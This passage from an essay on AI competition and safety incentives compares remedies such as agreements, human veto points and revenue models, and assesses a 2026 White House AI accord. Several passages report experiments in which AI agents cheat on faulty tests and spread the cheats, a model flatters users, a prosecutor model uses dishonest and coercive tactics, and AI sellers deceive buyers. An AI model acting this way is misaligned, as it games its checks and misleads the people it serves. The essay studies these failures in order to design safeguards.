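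An agreement among developers to slow down wouldn't fix a bad reward. The Old Bailey prosecutor had no rival and still invented evidence, and a developer with no competitors could still ship a model trained on a bad reward if nobody noticed the problem. Developers who agree to slow down might also use the agreement to protect their profits, as Hearst and Pulitzer planned to do in their draft truce.

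### Remedies for automation

If removing human judgment is the main cause, developers need people with the authority to stop or change what software does. Because they sell automation, developers can't simply go back to doing the work by hand and can only choose which decisions to leave to people.

The flattery episode shows that having people present isn't enough. A tester who thinks a model seems wrong needs the power to delay its launch, even without a metric that proves the problem. People should probably also control what agents learn from one another, since the rejected cheats kept spreading after a reviewer caught them. In Vaid's team experiments, one honest agent's warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Removing cheats from the record might work even better, but that needs testing.

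People can also set limits in advance. OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou when they tried to train one of its models on election content, but they found no comparable limit on training models to sell products or attract engagement. OpenAI kept the election limit despite competition, although restricting election content may cost it less than restricting sales would.

Competition makes such limits harder to keep when they reduce performance. Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the prosecutor's reward for each dishonest or coercive strategy it used. In the smaller model, this cut the use of those strategies by 57%, but training increased the prosecutor's effect on the juror by only 27%, compared with about 75% without the penalty.

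A company selling an AI salesperson would face the same choice. Its managers might accept a less persuasive product if every competitor also had to use the penalty, but using it alone would be riskier. A common rule could remove that added risk. Someone would still have to design the penalty, and in the experiment it reduced coercion more than it reduced false or misleading claims.

### Remedies for the pursuit of revenue

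If money is the main cause, a developer might need different owners or a different way of earning revenue. Patient owners could accept a slower launch. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model, fixed-fee subscriptions would give a chatbot company less reason than advertising to maximize the time users spend.

A fixed fee doesn't remove every bad incentive for AI developers. Subscribers still have to renew, so a developer could profit from flattery if it kept them from canceling. A company that charges per use also earns more when people use its model more. And changing the source of revenue wouldn't stop agents from cheating on a faulty test.

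Changing who owns an AI developer may not help for long if competition stays strong. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, intense competition can lower standards, especially those of nonprofits and unusually ethical suppliers. A developer with scruples would still need revenue from customers to pay for the computers it trains on. If a less careful company attracted those customers, the scrupulous developer's owners would have to accept a smaller role or find money elsewhere.

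The table compares what each remedy could leave behind when the causes interact.

| Remedy | What it changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and common rules | The cost of being more careful than rivals | Flawed rewards, and pressure for revenue |
| Human decision points | Who can stop a model or change its reward | Managers who overrule careful staff to keep up |
| Different owners or revenue | What managers gain from more use | Rivals that take users, and models that exploit their tests |

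One experiment shows how a remedy can fail when competition gets stronger. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers could deceive buyers in an online market. With reputation scores alone, deception was about equally common whether sellers faced higher fees, debt or a price war. Adding warrants, which gave honest sellers a cost advantage, nearly eliminated deception under higher fees and debt. But in a price war, deception was about as common as without warrants, because thin margins had reduced the advantage of being honest.

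This evidence comes from a simulation, but it suggests that AI regulators should ask whether developers could still afford a safeguard if a rival cut its prices or released a better model. A safeguard that works only while developers have money to spare may fail when competition is most intense.

### The White House commitments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a shared set of voluntary commitments with some outside oversight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to systems smarter than people.

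Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Because all six companies made the same promise, none of them should fall far behind the others by keeping it. But the promise is voluntary, so it gives a company little protection if another stops complying, and it doesn't apply to developers outside the accord. Shared controls also don't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so all six could hire auditors and keep racing each other.

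*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies a race model to the accord. It attributes racing to impatience, the risk that one developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement that reduced only the contest would leave the other two causes, so developers might still move faster than is best for everyone.

The auditors could make a stronger agreement possible later. If they can see a company's unreleased capabilities, they could check whether it is keeping to an agreed pace without telling its rivals exactly how far ahead it is. That would help with hidden capabilities while avoiding some of the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in open information.

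Internal safety teams are a remedy for lost human judgment, but their value depends on their powers, as suggested by reports that Reels teams at Meta could veto safety features. The new standards would be more effective if they let a safety team delay a release and required the company to record who overruled it and why. Auditors could then compare those records with revenue targets and rivals' launches, which would give direct evidence of why managers give up safeguards.
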